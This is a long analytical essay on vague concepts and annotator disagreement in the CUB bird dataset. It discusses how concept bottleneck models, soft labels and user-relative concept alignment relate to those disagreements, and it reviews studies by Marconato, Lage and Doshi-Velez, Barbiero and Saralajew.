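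The classic study of disagreement is McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978). They gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The students answered the same questions again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about items at both ends of the typicality scale. They consistently said that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items in the middle, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them. Verheyen, White and Égré report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that 17% of the answers went against the majority for that item, and that students changed 12% of their answers after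 a month. A 2006 replication found 19% and 10%.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data to see how closely the "yes" answers followed the typicality ratings. The answers mostly fitted a simple account in which people judge how similar an item is to an idealised member of the category and answer "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. But there were systematic exceptions, and when Hampton collected more data, he traced some of them to items that people weren't familiar with. A student who hardly knows what an item is may not know whether it belongs to the category, even if there is a definite answer, so not all of the disagreement in the original study is evidence of vagueness.

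Some of the research that Hampton reviews also weakens the argument from hidden natures, at least as an account of how laypeople use words. In one of his earlier experiments, he described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved exactly like a horse. Only a third of the participants said it was really a zebra. Hampton cautions that some participants may have believed that a diet could change an animal's physical nature, or may not have been thinking about species at all. Barbara Malt found that people consider where a liquid comes from and what it is used for, as well as its chemistry, when deciding whether it counts as water.

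### When the same person changes their answer

Disagreement between people can easily be explained without vagueness if each person has a definite boundary but in a different place. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind person who gives a light a different colour name from everyone else, without feeling any uncertainty about it. But someone with a definite boundary should give the same answer a month later, so differences between students can't explain why the same student says in March that bookends are furniture and in April that they aren't.

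The two percentages also show that neither explanation is enough alone. Suppose that students had no settled opinions of their own, and that each item simply had some probability of getting a "yes", the same for everyone. If a share *m* of the answers to an item went against the majority, then the probability that a given student would change their answer between sessions would be:

2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

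For an item where 30% of answers go against the majority, this is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Since *m* is never more than one half, the result is never less than *m*. So with 17% of answers against the majority, students would have changed at least 17% of their answers, but they changed only 12%. Part of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people, unless the students remembered many of their answers. But stable differences can't be the whole explanation, because then hardly anyone would have changed an answer.

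People changed their answers more often about bookends than about apples or chairs. Slips could account for some of the changes, but they should be about equally common for all three. Verheyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 60 psychology students in Leuven to judge 132 pairs of items and categories twice in about a month. Most of the pairs were deliberately borderline. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as "fish" and "sports". Only eight of the 132 items got the same answer twice from every student, and all eight were clear members of their category, such as goldfish, tennis and hammers.

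Verheyen and colleagues also asked what changed between the two sessions. A student might keep the same criterion for a sport but require a little more physical effort in April than in March. Or the student might switch criteria, first counting anything competitive as a sport, including chess, and later anything strenuous, including hiking. They used a statistical model that sorts sets of answers into two groups according to the criteria they seem to reflect. For 73% of the students, the model put the two sets of answers in different groups for at least one of six categories.

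Verheyen and colleagues note that that figure is probably too high for categories in general, because they chose categories in which earlier studies had already found two competing criteria. They also leave open whether people switch criteria for perceptual categories. For a word like "grey", a drifting threshold seems more likely than a complete change of meaning.

None of this refutes epistemicism, because someone guessing near a hidden boundary would also change their answers. The retest results do count against the simpler idea that people classify things by consulting a fixed mental definition. They also mean that when a single worker labels a borderline wing once, as in CUB, the recorded 0 or 1 depends partly on which day the worker saw it.

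Some evidence also suggests that people don't have to treat the middle of a colour range as borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness cites Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. So a worker who marks a wing of doubtful colour "definitely" grey isn't necessarily careless.

### Inches, colours and shapes

This applies to some bird attributes more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, which some method of inquiry would settle, from *absolute* ones, which no possible method would. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can weigh and measure him and calculate his body mass index. He is a relative borderline case if this or some other method would settle the question.

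CUB's size bands produce mostly relative cases. "Medium" begins at 9 inches, and no worker could tell from a photograph whether a bird is just under or just over that length. Measuring the bird would usually settle the question, but a few birds could fall on either side depending on how far the neck is stretched.

Nothing comparable settles the colour of a wing. An ornithologist could hold the bird in daylight and measure exactly how much light of each wavelength its feathers reflect. She could then work out precisely which colour chip the wing matches, but her measurements would not settle whether chip 96 is grey.

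Like colour terms, shape terms have no sharp boundaries. Callipers can measure a bill's length and width, but they can't determine the proportions that separate a cone-shaped bill from a dagger-shaped one. The bill-length attributes are a mixed case. A ruler can show whether the bill or the head is longer, but one of the options is "about the same as head", and measurement can't settle how much difference "about" allows.

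Since 82 of the 112 standard concepts are colours, most of the concepts can have absolute borderline cases, but this doesn't show how many of the photographs contain one. A crow's wing is clearly black, and annotators would find little to disagree about if the dataset contained only crows and swans.

A written definition can clarify an ambiguous word without departing from ordinary usage, because it only has to say which existing meaning is intended. Making a vague word precise changes its meaning, as when someone announces that "child" means anyone under 18 for some special purpose. So a protocol that defines "white wing" as "any white on the wing" selects one of the phrase's existing meanings, but a protocol that ends grey at chip 99 introduces a new one. That definition may still be good if it is simple, useful and close to normal usage.

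### Disagreement as information

In machine learning, this view usually appears as a criticism of majority voting. Suppose ten workers judge whether each of two wings is grey. All ten say the first is grey, but only six say the second is. A majority vote labels both wings grey, so anyone who trains or tests a model on those labels can't tell that the workers disagreed about the second one.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that the ideal of a single correct answer is outdated for tasks that involve interpretation. They propose "crowd truth", in which many people annotate the same item and the spread of their answers represents the range of reasonable interpretations. Their examples are sentences, not photographs. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) develops this into a method and gives two reasons why datasets usually fail to record disagreement: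 they have too few annotators to show the full range of opinion, or their developers combine the answers in a way that forces a consensus. CUB has the first problem, because it has only one worker per label.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes this variation from noise. It attributes the variation to genuine disagreement, subjectivity and questions with several plausible answers, and argues that it affects data, modelling and evaluation. In evaluation, for example, if 60% of workers would call the doubtful wing grey and the dataset contains only one worker's label, a model that always answers "grey" for such wings will match the label 60% of the time. The other 40% would count as errors in its concept accuracy, even though the model was not wrong about any of the birds. No model could do better without knowing which worker had labelled which photograph.

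The idea now has a sizeable literature. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on data annotation from seven major venues between 2020 and 2025, narrowing 30,897 records to 3,042. They call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise, and say that annotation practices lead into a "consensus trap".

There is a strong case for keeping the individual answers, because a developer can calculate the majority from a six-to-four split but can't recover the split from the majority. Aroyo and Welty make a much stronger claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and has most to do with agreement and consensus. But the legs of a swimming duck have a colour whatever the crowd thinks. Vagueness doesn't give much support to this relativism either, since epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories all leave the clear cases clear.

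A six-to-four split among annotators doesn't show whether the wing was a borderline case or four people weren't paying attention. A developer who treats all disagreement as meaningful will also preserve the annotators' mistakes.

### Three things that 0.6 can mean

Many developers who accept this view replace the 0 or 1 with a soft label, a number between 0 and 1. A soft label of 0.6 can mean at least three things.

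| What 0.6 stands for | Example | What a clearer view of the bird would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probability that the concept is present | A swimming duck whose hidden legs are probably orange | Move the label to 0 or 1 |
| The degree to which the concept is present | A wing in full view that matches chip 96 | Leave it at about 0.6 |
| The share of annotators who marked it present | Six workers out of ten | Depends on why the other four disagreed |

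The numbers also combine differently depending on what they measure. Suppose a wing has 0.6 for "grey" and 0.4 for "blue". If these are probabilities and the wing must be one or the other, the probability that it is grey or blue is 1. If they are degrees of truth, the usual rule gives "grey or blue" the higher value, 0.6. Critics of degree theories cite cases like this as objections, because people who hesitate between two descriptions are usually much more willing to assert "one or the other" than either alone. If the numbers are shares of annotators who answered separate questions about grey and blue, they don't determine the share who marked at least one colour, because some annotators may have marked both and others neither.

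The share of annotators who choose a label can differ from the degree to which the label applies. Imagine a wing that is very slightly more grey than blue, and ten careful workers who all see this. If the form makes them choose one colour, all ten choose grey, so the share is 1 while the degree is only a little over 0.5. Conversely, if six workers out of ten count the white patches on the mockingbird's wing as a "white wing", the share is 0.6, though no worker has any doubt about the wing. Small groups also add sampling error. If 60% of all workers would mark a concept present, the share in a random group of ten will quite often be 0.4 or 0.8.

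The output of a concept bottleneck model has the same problem. A user who reads "grey wing: 0.6" as a probability may reasonably look more closely to settle the matter. That helps if the wing is in shadow, but not if it is in plain view and matches chip 96. In that case, a user who feels obliged to enter 1 or 0 will replace a fair description with a worse one.

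## The view that a concept means what its user takes the name to mean

The first two views differ over whether a wing between grey and brown has a correct label, but both are about the word "grey" as people generally use it. A third view is about what "grey" means to the particular person who reads "grey wing" on a screen. If that person uses "grey" in an unusual way, a model can match every label in its dataset and still mislead them.

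Marconato, Passerini and Teso give a mathematical version of this view in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). They treat interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person, so a concept interpretable to one user may not be to another. For example, a doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient. They also complain that developers usually take concept annotations from existing datasets, where a familiar name may have a meaning incompatible with the user's.

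### Factors, scores and a person's own concepts

The argument uses three sets of variables:

- **G**, the generative factors, are whatever causes the image to look as it does. For a photograph of a bird, they include the pigments in its feathers, its size, its pose and the light.
- **M**, the machine's representation, is the set of numbers that a model computes from the image. In a CBM, these include the concept scores.
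- **H**, the human concepts, are the features that a particular person picks out in the same image and has names for.

The model and the person both receive the image, and neither has direct access to the factors behind it.

Marconato and colleagues give two examples to show that H is not simply the part of G that people have words for. A colour-blind observer can't tell certain wavelengths of light apart, even though those wavelengths help to cause the image. And biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and talk about how red the apple is. They write that redness is not causally related to the apple's appearance. This is an odd claim about a colour, but they seem to mean that people have the category "red" because it is useful to them, not because it is one of the causes a biologist would list. They conclude that a person's concepts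 are, by definition, understandable to that person.

This view fits quite well with the idea that nothing in the world marks where grey ends. A user may still draw a line somewhere, and what they understand by "grey wing" depends on that line.

### The name transfer game

Names belong to the person's concepts at first, and the question is when they can safely be applied to the model's scores. Suppose a model has several unnamed scores. A user has a display that shows the scores and a knob for each of their own concepts. Turning up the "size" knob makes the bird in the picture larger and changes nothing else in the picture. If the third score rises every time and the other scores stay the same, the user can name the third score "size".

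Turning a knob is what causality researchers call an intervention, which means setting a variable to some value regardless of what would normally cause it. (A CBM user's intervention changes a predicted concept, not the image.) This matters because features tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. If most of the large birds in a dataset are black, a score for blackness will tend to be higher for larger birds, and a user who only looked at examples might name it "size". Turning the size knob would reveal the mistake, because the score wouldn't change.

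In a CBM the concept names come with the labels, so nobody needs the game to assign them. Marconato and colleagues still want users to be able to match each of the model's concepts with one of their own, and the game tests whether they can. If a user makes a wing greyer, by their own understanding of "grey", the score called "grey wing" should rise.

Researchers can run this test on artificial images such as those in dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background, because they can adjust the properties of each shape directly. They can't do this with CUB's photographs of real birds, though image editing might come close, so for CUB the test is closer to a thought experiment than a practical procedure.

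### Two conditions for alignment

Marconato and colleagues call the model's concepts aligned with the user's if each score can be written as:

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out the one human concept that goes with score j, and N_j is independent random noise. The function μ_j turns the value of the concept into a score. (They first state the definition for the factors in G that a person can understand, and then point out that it also works for H.) Every human concept in question must have at least one score, and two conditions must hold:

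1. While H_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if someone forcibly changes all the other concepts.
2. As H_π(j) increases, the average value of M_j over the noise either always rises or always falls. For a rising score, this means that E[μ_j(h′, N_j)] > E[μ_j(h, N_j)] whenever h′ > h.

A score for "large" that also rises when the bird is black fails the first condition. The second condition allows linear or nonlinear changes to the user's scale, so a size score could be in inches, centimetres or the logarithm of either. A model may also have several scores for the same concept, such as one for temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

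The second condition also allows a score to fall as the property it is named after increases. If a score labelled "large" fell as birds got larger, a user with a knob would soon notice, but a user who saw only the label and the number would be badly misled. Marconato and colleagues say that developers can tighten the condition for a given application, and a CBM presumably needs the stricter version, in which the score must rise with the property.

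People's concepts don't always change separately, either. Anyone who knows that hot metal changes colour would expect the "temperature" knob to affect the "colour" score, and a user who makes a bird's belly browner usually makes it less grey. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks of related concepts. In CUB, the scores for different belly colours could mix, but a change to the belly must not directly affect the scores for the bill. The user must also be able to anticipate how the scores within a block will change. Marconato and colleagues admit that a single accepted definition is hard to give because this depends on what the user knows and can work out.

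### Why disentanglement is not enough

Machine-learning researchers often hope to make a model interpretable by *disentangling* its representation, so that each score carries information about at most one factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to their first condition. The invented scores below show why they add the second.

| Bird's size | First score | Second score |
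| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both scores depend only on size, so both are disentangled. But the second score falls and then rises as size increases, and a user who saw it drop from 0.7 to 0.1 would probably think the bird had become smaller. A sufficiently flexible classifier could predict the species equally well from either score, so species accuracy might not reveal the problem. A score that gave small and large birds the same value would be even worse, because nobody could recover the bird's size from it.

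### Why matching the labels is not enough

Concept accuracy can be perfect without alignment, partly because scores are rounded before accuracy is measured. Suppose a model's score for "black crown" is 0.95 on photographs of Gray Catbirds and 0.75 on other birds with black caps. Both scores round to 1, which matches the labels, but the second half of the model can still use the difference between them to identify catbirds. This is concept leakage, in which a score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a score for "red" is also high for a few blue objects. If the model uses that score to classify one of those blue objects, its explanation will be that the object is red.

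To measure leakage, they choose a task for which the concepts should be useless and compare two classifiers:

Λ = (best average log-likelihood with the concept scores) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

For example, developers could train a model on dSprites with labels for shape and size, keeping every shape in the centre of the image. The new task is to say whether a shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Neither concept describes position, but Marconato and colleagues report that such concept scores can predict the answer better than chance, even when the model was trained with full concept labels.

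They prove that aligned concepts have no leakage. They also claim that leakage is zero only if the scores contain no information about the other factors, but the inequality they use to show this runs in the wrong direction. For example, a size score that also tracked position would show no leakage on a task that depended only on colour. Low leakage on one task is therefore weak evidence of alignment.

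Concept accuracy also doesn't measure whether the user means what the annotators meant. Even without leakage, a model that matches its labels is aligned with whoever produced them, and Marconato and colleagues point out that this is often not the user. In CUB, the annotators were anonymous crowd workers, and the class-level labels, which were set by majority vote, may not match what any one worker had in mind.

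### Two users and the word "large"

Even a small difference in meaning can matter. In an invented example, not from the paper, Ruth calls a bird large if it is longer than 25 cm, and Tom does so only if it is longer than 35 cm.

| Bird | Approximate length | Large for Ruth? | Large for Tom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song Sparrow | 15 cm | No | No |
| Blue Jay | 28 cm | Yes | No |
| American Crow | 45 cm | Yes | Yes |

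Whichever label the jay gets, it will be wrong for either Ruth or Tom. More careful annotators won't help, because neither Ruth nor Tom has made a mistake about the bird. If 20% of the photographs show birds between 25 and 35 cm long, a model that labels every bird over 25 cm "large" is 100% accurate for Ruth and 80% accurate for Tom. No other labelling raises their average accuracy above 90%, because any label given to a photograph in that 20% is wrong for one of them.

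A graded score for length can serve both of them. It rises with the bird's size, as the second condition requires, and each user can apply their own cut-off to it. Software could learn the cut-offs from users' answers. If the birds are between 10 and 70 cm long, Tom could first say whether a 40 cm bird is large, and each answer would halve the range in which his cut-off could lie. Six answers would narrow the range to less than 1 cm. That precision would be pointless if Tom's cut-off drifts from week to week, but three or four answers would still be useful.

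The graded score also makes corrections safer. If the model learned "large" from labels that fit Ruth's cut-off, Tom's correction of the jay to "not large" would backfire, like the earlier user's correction to "medium size". But if the model estimates length and is given Tom's cut-off, "not large" can be converted to "35 cm or shorter". The model's estimate of 28 cm is already in that range, so it doesn't have to change.

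This works because Ruth and Tom are judging the same measurement. It would also work for "white wing", since one score for how much of the wing is white could serve both a user who requires nearly all of it to be white and a user who accepts any white at all. It wouldn't work for someone who takes "large" to mean heavy. A Great Blue Heron is usually longer than a Canada Goose but weighs less, so the heron gets the higher length score even though this user would call the goose larger. She needs a different score, and so does a user who thinks a bird's crown is a tuft of feathers.

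### When the user is mistaken

The last of these users seems to be wrong, but the framework cannot represent this mistake, because H is whatever the user has in mind. A critic could reasonably object that a model for identifying birds should not learn a beginner's misunderstanding of "crown". If ordinary speakers defer to experts about technical terms, "crown" already refers to the top of the head, even when the beginner uses it.

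A defender of the view can reply that communication requires alignment, but that this doesn't determine whether the model or the user should change. Developers can adapt the model to the user, or they can teach the user what the name means, perhaps with a small diagram beside it. For "crown", teaching is clearly better. Even if a user's willingness to defer to ornithologists determines what their word refers to, they will still misread "black crown: 0.9" until someone explains what ornithologists mean by "crown".

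No one is an expert on what "large" means, so it makes more sense to adapt the model to Ruth and Tom. The third view is therefore more convincing for everyday words than for technical ones.

### How close is close enough

Marconato and colleagues grant that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since slight differences in meaning are unlikely to matter much. They cite evidence that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. Alignment also doesn't have to cover every concept or every input. A model that judges whether apples are ripe may need to agree with its user about "red" but not about "blue". If a dataset contained only sparrows and crows, Ruth and Tom would never find out that they disagree about "large".

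Marconato and colleagues leave the acceptable amount of mismatch to each application, so someone has to measure the mismatch, which is difficult. They recommend a separate test for each condition. For the first, researchers change the other factors and check whether the score stays the same. For the second, they check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in its average score. Both tests require known values for the user's concepts, and Marconato and colleagues say no existing metric is suitable for concepts that influence one another. Their mathematics also can't show whether real people's meanings differ enough to cause trouble, which is an empirical question.

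They add that alignment doesn't guarantee understanding. A user who shares every concept with the model may still misread its explanation if distracted, confused or overloaded with information.

### Separate truths and shared tests

A more serious difficulty is that this view makes it hard for researchers to compare models. If the correct labels depend on the user, the 97% concept accuracy of Koh and colleagues' bird models would vary from person to person, and a model that is better for Ruth may be worse for Tom.

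Evaluation is still objective on this view, because whether a model's output matches Tom's answers is a question of fact. A developer could test a model with 50 users and report the average and the worst result. For size, most of the evaluation could be the same for everyone, because developers can check the estimated lengths with a ruler and need to check only the cut-offs against individuals. Colour varies in more than one way, so developers would first have to agree on a scale for "grey".

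If two doctors mean different things by "oedema" and a model adapts to each of them, each will see the word they expect, so they won't notice that they disagree. In a hospital, where doctors need to communicate with one another, it is probably better for them and the model to use one written definition. A defender of the third view can accept this by saying that the relevant concepts are the profession's rather than each doctor's. But this brings the third view close to the first, because there is then a correct label for everyone who follows the same protocol.

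Personal labels also take a long time to collect. At two seconds for each of CUB's 1.3 million image-concept pairs, one user would need more than 700 hours to label them all. Marconato and colleagues accept that this effort is hard to reduce. Crowd workers often lack the expertise for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Annotations collected from online sources or language models may omit a concept that the user needs or mix several meanings together, and they aren't guaranteed to match how a given person understands the concepts.

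Marconato and colleagues suggest training a model on generic labels first and then adjusting it with a small number of labels from the user. Another option is to ask the user only about the concepts that are least aligned. Finding those concepts would require estimating alignment before having the user's labels, and they call this an open question.

Starting from a model that is already well aligned would help a great deal. In the related task of extracting a user's yes-or-no concepts from an existing network, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of concepts if the network's representation is aligned with them. If it isn't, the number can double with each added concept. Ten concepts would need roughly ten examples in the first case and as many as 1,024 in the second.

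### Learning a concept from one person's feedback

A cheaper approach is to ask the user what belongs to a concept instead of asking for labels on individual cases. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, do this for tables of counts, such as the number of times that each diagnosis, prescription or procedure appears in a patient's medical record. Each concept is a list of features, and it is present if at least one of them appears in the record:

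c_j = 1 if Σ_i A_ij x_i ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

x_i is the number of times that feature i appears, and A_ij is 1 if that feature is on the list for concept j. The user and the program build each list together:

1. The user names one feature for each concept, such as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety for "anxiety".
2. The program finds the features that would most improve its predictions if it added them to the list. From this top group, it proposes the one that the user seems most likely to accept, judging by the user's earlier answers about similar features.
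3. The user accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. If the user accepts, the program adds the feature and refits the part of the model that predicts the outcome. It then makes another proposal.

A user might accept the anxiety drug lorazepam as part of the concept "anxiety" but reject insomnia, even if including insomnia would make the predictions more accurate. The program therefore can't change what "anxiety" means just to improve its results.

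Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two datasets. In the first, the model predicted from the words in reviews whether a restaurant had a good or a bad rating. In the second, it predicted whether patients with depression would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. With ten proposals per concept, the results were:

| Method | Concept accuracy, restaurants | Concept accuracy, patients | Outcome accuracy, restaurants | Outcome accuracy, patients |
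| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lage and Doshi-Velez's method | 70.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| User labels individual cases | 61.2% | 59.8% | 75.3% | 58.1% |
| User guides a topic model | 59.6% | 64.8% | 81.1% | 61.1% |
| Random forest without concepts | – | – | 93.5% | 67.0% |

For a fixed number of interactions, their method matched the intended concepts considerably better than the two alternatives. However, it predicted the outcome less accurately than a random forest, a standard method that uses no concepts, and the gap was large for restaurants.

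These comparisons used a simulated user rather than real people. It accepted any proposed feature that was on the list Lage and Doshi-Velez had written by hand for the concept. This user had a definite concept, never changed it and never made a mistake, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes people's concepts difficult. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively with users, and that a person might accept a feature that makes the list a worse match for their own concept. Lorazepam could be such a feature for anxiety, because doctors also give it to stop seizures, and accepting it would cause the model to mark some patients with epilepsy as anxious.

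The method depends on features with names. A user can say whether lorazepam has to do with anxiety, but not whether a particular pixel has to do with "grey wing", so the method doesn't transfer easily to photographs of birds.

Marconato and colleagues cite this method and an interactive method by Erculiani and colleagues (2023) as notable exceptions to the practice of taking concept labels from general sources. They note that neither deals with concept leakage. But each of Lage and Doshi-Velez's concepts is a readable list with a value of 0 or 1, so a user can inspect everything that goes into it. Marconato and colleagues know of only one CBM designed explicitly for alignment, their own earlier model GlanceNets, which aligns its concepts with the factors that generate the images rather than with a particular user's concepts.

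### Alignment as a choice of translation

More recently, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, also defined interpretability relative to a user, but without assuming access to the generative factors. They compare two ways of reaching an answer. The model can make its prediction and someone can translate the result into the user's terms, or someone can translate the model's inputs first and the user can then work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if the two answers are always the same:

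τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here m is the model's reasoning, h is the user's and τ is the translation. If the two sides agree only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on what concepts mean and paid less attention to how a model gets from concepts to a prediction. Even if "black crown" means the same thing to a user as it does in the model, the user may not know why the model treats it as evidence for a catbird.

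They call a translation sound if it preserves concepts, so that any object that fits the original term also fits the translated one. By this test, Ruth's "large" does not translate into Tom's "large", because the jay fits Ruth's term but not Tom's.

Several translations can be sound at the same time. In one example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model uses two concepts with Latin names, "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one), to predict whether a digit is even. Its "unum" score is high for a picture of a zero, but it still correctly predicts that the digit is even. The model has swapped the two names, and you can't tell this from its predictions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore treat alignment as choosing the right translation from among the sound ones, which requires extra information.

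That information usually comes from the concept labels. Barbiero and colleagues write that developers typically find a sound translation by minimising the difference between the model's concepts and a reference distribution, and they count Koh and colleagues' models among those aligned during training. In their notation the reference distribution is the user's, but in CUB it comes from crowd workers. If those workers shared Ruth's idea of "large", this training would align the model with Ruth, and Tom would still misread its output about jays.

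## Where the disagreements in the CUB bird labels come from

In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found more than 200,000 conflicts between a crowd worker's label and the label for the species. They named three sources: parts that the photograph doesn't show, voting that erases differences within a species, and workers' mistakes. For example, a worker may mark a wing "grey" when the species label is "not grey". Someone who believes in correct labels will suspect a mistake, while someone who doubts that "grey" has a sharp boundary will suspect that the wing is a brownish grey. Someone who thinks that concepts depend on their users will ask what the worker took "grey wing" to mean.

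### How often the two sets of labels conflict

Image-level and class-level labels match for about 82% of image-concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the pairs where the worker was "definitely" sure, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to about 84%.

They also report the direction of the conflicts. In 64–65% of them, the worker marked the concept present and the class-level label is "absent". Applied to all 112 concepts, the percentages work out as follows:

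| Type of conflict | Share of conflicts | Share of all pairs | Average number per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker "present", class-level label "absent" | 64–65% | about 11.6% | 13 |
| Worker "absent", class-level label "present" | 35–36% | about 6.4% | 7 |
| Both types | 100% | about 18% | 20 |

Most class-level labels are "absent", so workers have far more opportunities to add a concept than to leave one out. A fair comparison of the two types depends on the share of class-level labels that are "present", which the audit doesn't report. If the share is 20%, workers contradict 32% of the "present" labels but only 14.5% of the "absent" ones. If it were 10%, they would have rejected 64% of the "present" labels, which can't happen if the vote counted every photograph. The "present" labels are less reliable than the "absent" ones as long as they make up less than about 36% of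 the total.

On the same assumption, kappa is about 0.49, so the labels agree much less than 82% suggests. Of the concepts that workers marked present, 46% are labeled absent at the class level.

Workers' certainty makes little difference to how often their answers conflict with the class-level labels. The "definitely" answers conflict 16% of the time and cover 55% of pairs, so they account for about half of all conflicts. The remaining pairs, where workers were less sure or couldn't see the part, conflict about 20% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and doesn't come mainly from low-confidence labels. This test is limited because each certainty mark covers a whole group of attributes, so a worker could mark a group of colours "definitely" while being unsure about one of them.

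### A red crown in 40% of the photographs

Majority voting can produce conflicts even when nobody makes a mistake. Most CUB species have about 60 photographs. Suppose 24 photographs of a species, or 40%, show males with a red crown, and the other 36 show females with a brown crown. Suppose also that every crown is visible and every worker labels it correctly.

Workers marked "red crown" in fewer than half of the 60 photographs, so the vote marks it absent in all of them, including the 24 photographs of males, where it is visible. They marked "brown crown" in at least half, so the vote marks it present in all 60, including those of males. Each photograph of a male therefore has two conflicts, for a total of 48. Separate labels for males and females would remove all 48 without changing any worker's answer.

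Evaluation with these labels can give the more accurate model a lower score. A model that correctly reports the crown colour in every photograph would have a concept accuracy of 60% on both "red crown" and "brown crown", while one that recognises the species, ignores the crown and always gives the same two answers for that species would score 100% on both.

Simulated interventions have the same problem. Koh and colleagues use the class-level labels as the simulated expert's corrections, so if the model correctly predicts a red crown for one of the males, the correction changes the prediction to "absent".

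The 112 standard concepts include no red features, but the list in PyTorch Concepts includes "yellow crown". The male American Three-toed Woodpecker has a yellow crown and the female doesn't, so either result of the vote for that species gives one sex the wrong label.

### Hidden parts and mistakes

Saralajew and colleagues give examples of the other two sources. In one photograph, the class-level labels include a leg colour and a size that the auditors judged impossible to observe from the picture. In another, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked body and tail concepts as present. They write that such cases are frequent but don't estimate how many of the conflicts each source causes.

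They do call observability "a primary driver of annotation noise". Their main evidence is that agreement is lower for tail attributes and fine details of shape, which workers often can't see, than for attributes such as overall colour.

But attributes that are hard to see are often also hard to classify, so comparing groups of concepts can't separate these two explanations for disagreement. For example, "rounded wings" and "pointed wings" are both among the 112 concepts. Workers may disagree about a perched bird because its folded wing hides the shape, but they may also disagree about a fully spread wing that is somewhere between rounded and pointed. It also isn't clear which attributes count as visible, since the audit lists size as consistently visible but also as an example of something the photograph doesn't show.

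### What the direction of the conflicts can show

The direction of the conflicts suggests that hidden parts are not the main cause. When a worker can't see a bird's legs and leaves every leg colour at 0, the class-level label may still be "orange legs", which is the rarer type of conflict. Saralajew and colleagues attribute that type mainly to hidden parts, and the more common type to voting. If they are right, hidden parts cause at most 36% of the conflicts.

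Each source of disagreement can cause conflicts in either direction. The example below has five invented species with 100 photographs each. Each worker answers one question about colour and marks one option, or none if that part of the bird is hidden.

| What the photographs show and how workers answer | Only the worker's label is "present" | Only the class-level label is "present" |
| --- | --- | --- |
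| 40 males have red crowns and 60 females have brown ones | 40 | 40 |
| All the birds have orange legs, hidden in 30 photographs | 0 | 30 |
| All the birds have orange legs, hidden in 60 photographs | 40 | 0 |
| All the birds have grey wings, but 10 workers click "brown" by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| All the wings are between grey and brown: 45 workers choose grey, 45 brown and 10 buff | 100 | 0 |

The example with 60 hidden pairs of legs assumes that the vote counts every photograph. Koh and colleagues don't explicitly say whether their vote skipped answers about hidden parts. If it did, "orange legs" would win, and all 60 conflicts would be of the other type.

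Real variation and simple mistakes both replace one colour with another, so they add equally to the two columns. But the columns average 13 and 7 per photograph, which means workers marked about six more concepts as present than the class-level labels include. Those six come instead from concepts marked by some workers, but by too few for the species to receive the label.

Vagueness is only one possible explanation for the surplus. Workers may often have divided an in-between colour among several names, as in Koh and colleagues' example of red and rufous bellies. But a species with three differently coloured plumages would also produce a surplus, as would legs that are under water in most photographs. A worker who ticks two colours for a patterned wing also adds to the surplus when only one of them wins the vote.

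The "definitely" answers test visibility somewhat better. Workers presumably didn't choose "definitely" for parts they couldn't see, so keeping only those answers should remove most of the conflicts caused directly by hidden parts. About half of the conflicts remain, and the share in which only the worker's label is "present" rises slightly. Hidden parts could still cause some of the remaining conflicts indirectly, by keeping a concept from winning the vote. But the audit's evidence supports visibility as one important cause among several, not as the main one.

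### Can a model predict when workers will depart from the vote?

An appendix to the audit gives more direct evidence on whether the conflicts reflect real differences between birds. Saralajew and colleagues trained one concept bottleneck model on the workers' image-level labels and another on the class-level labels, then tested each against both sets of labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy on image-level labels | Accuracy on class-level labels |
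| --- | --- | --- |
| Image-level | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Class-level | 81.1% | 94.6% |

A model trained on workers' answers was slightly worse at predicting workers' answers than a model not trained on them (80.0% against 81.1%). If workers disagreed with the class-level labels mainly because they saw real differences, such as a female's brown crown, the first model should have learned some of those differences and predicted better than the second.

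This suggests that many of the departures are hard to predict from the picture. Careless clicks, arbitrary choices about borderline colours, and answers from workers who read the names differently would all be hard to predict. But the result doesn't rule out real differences between birds. The models had only about 24 training photographs per species, and a better network might have learned to distinguish the sexes.

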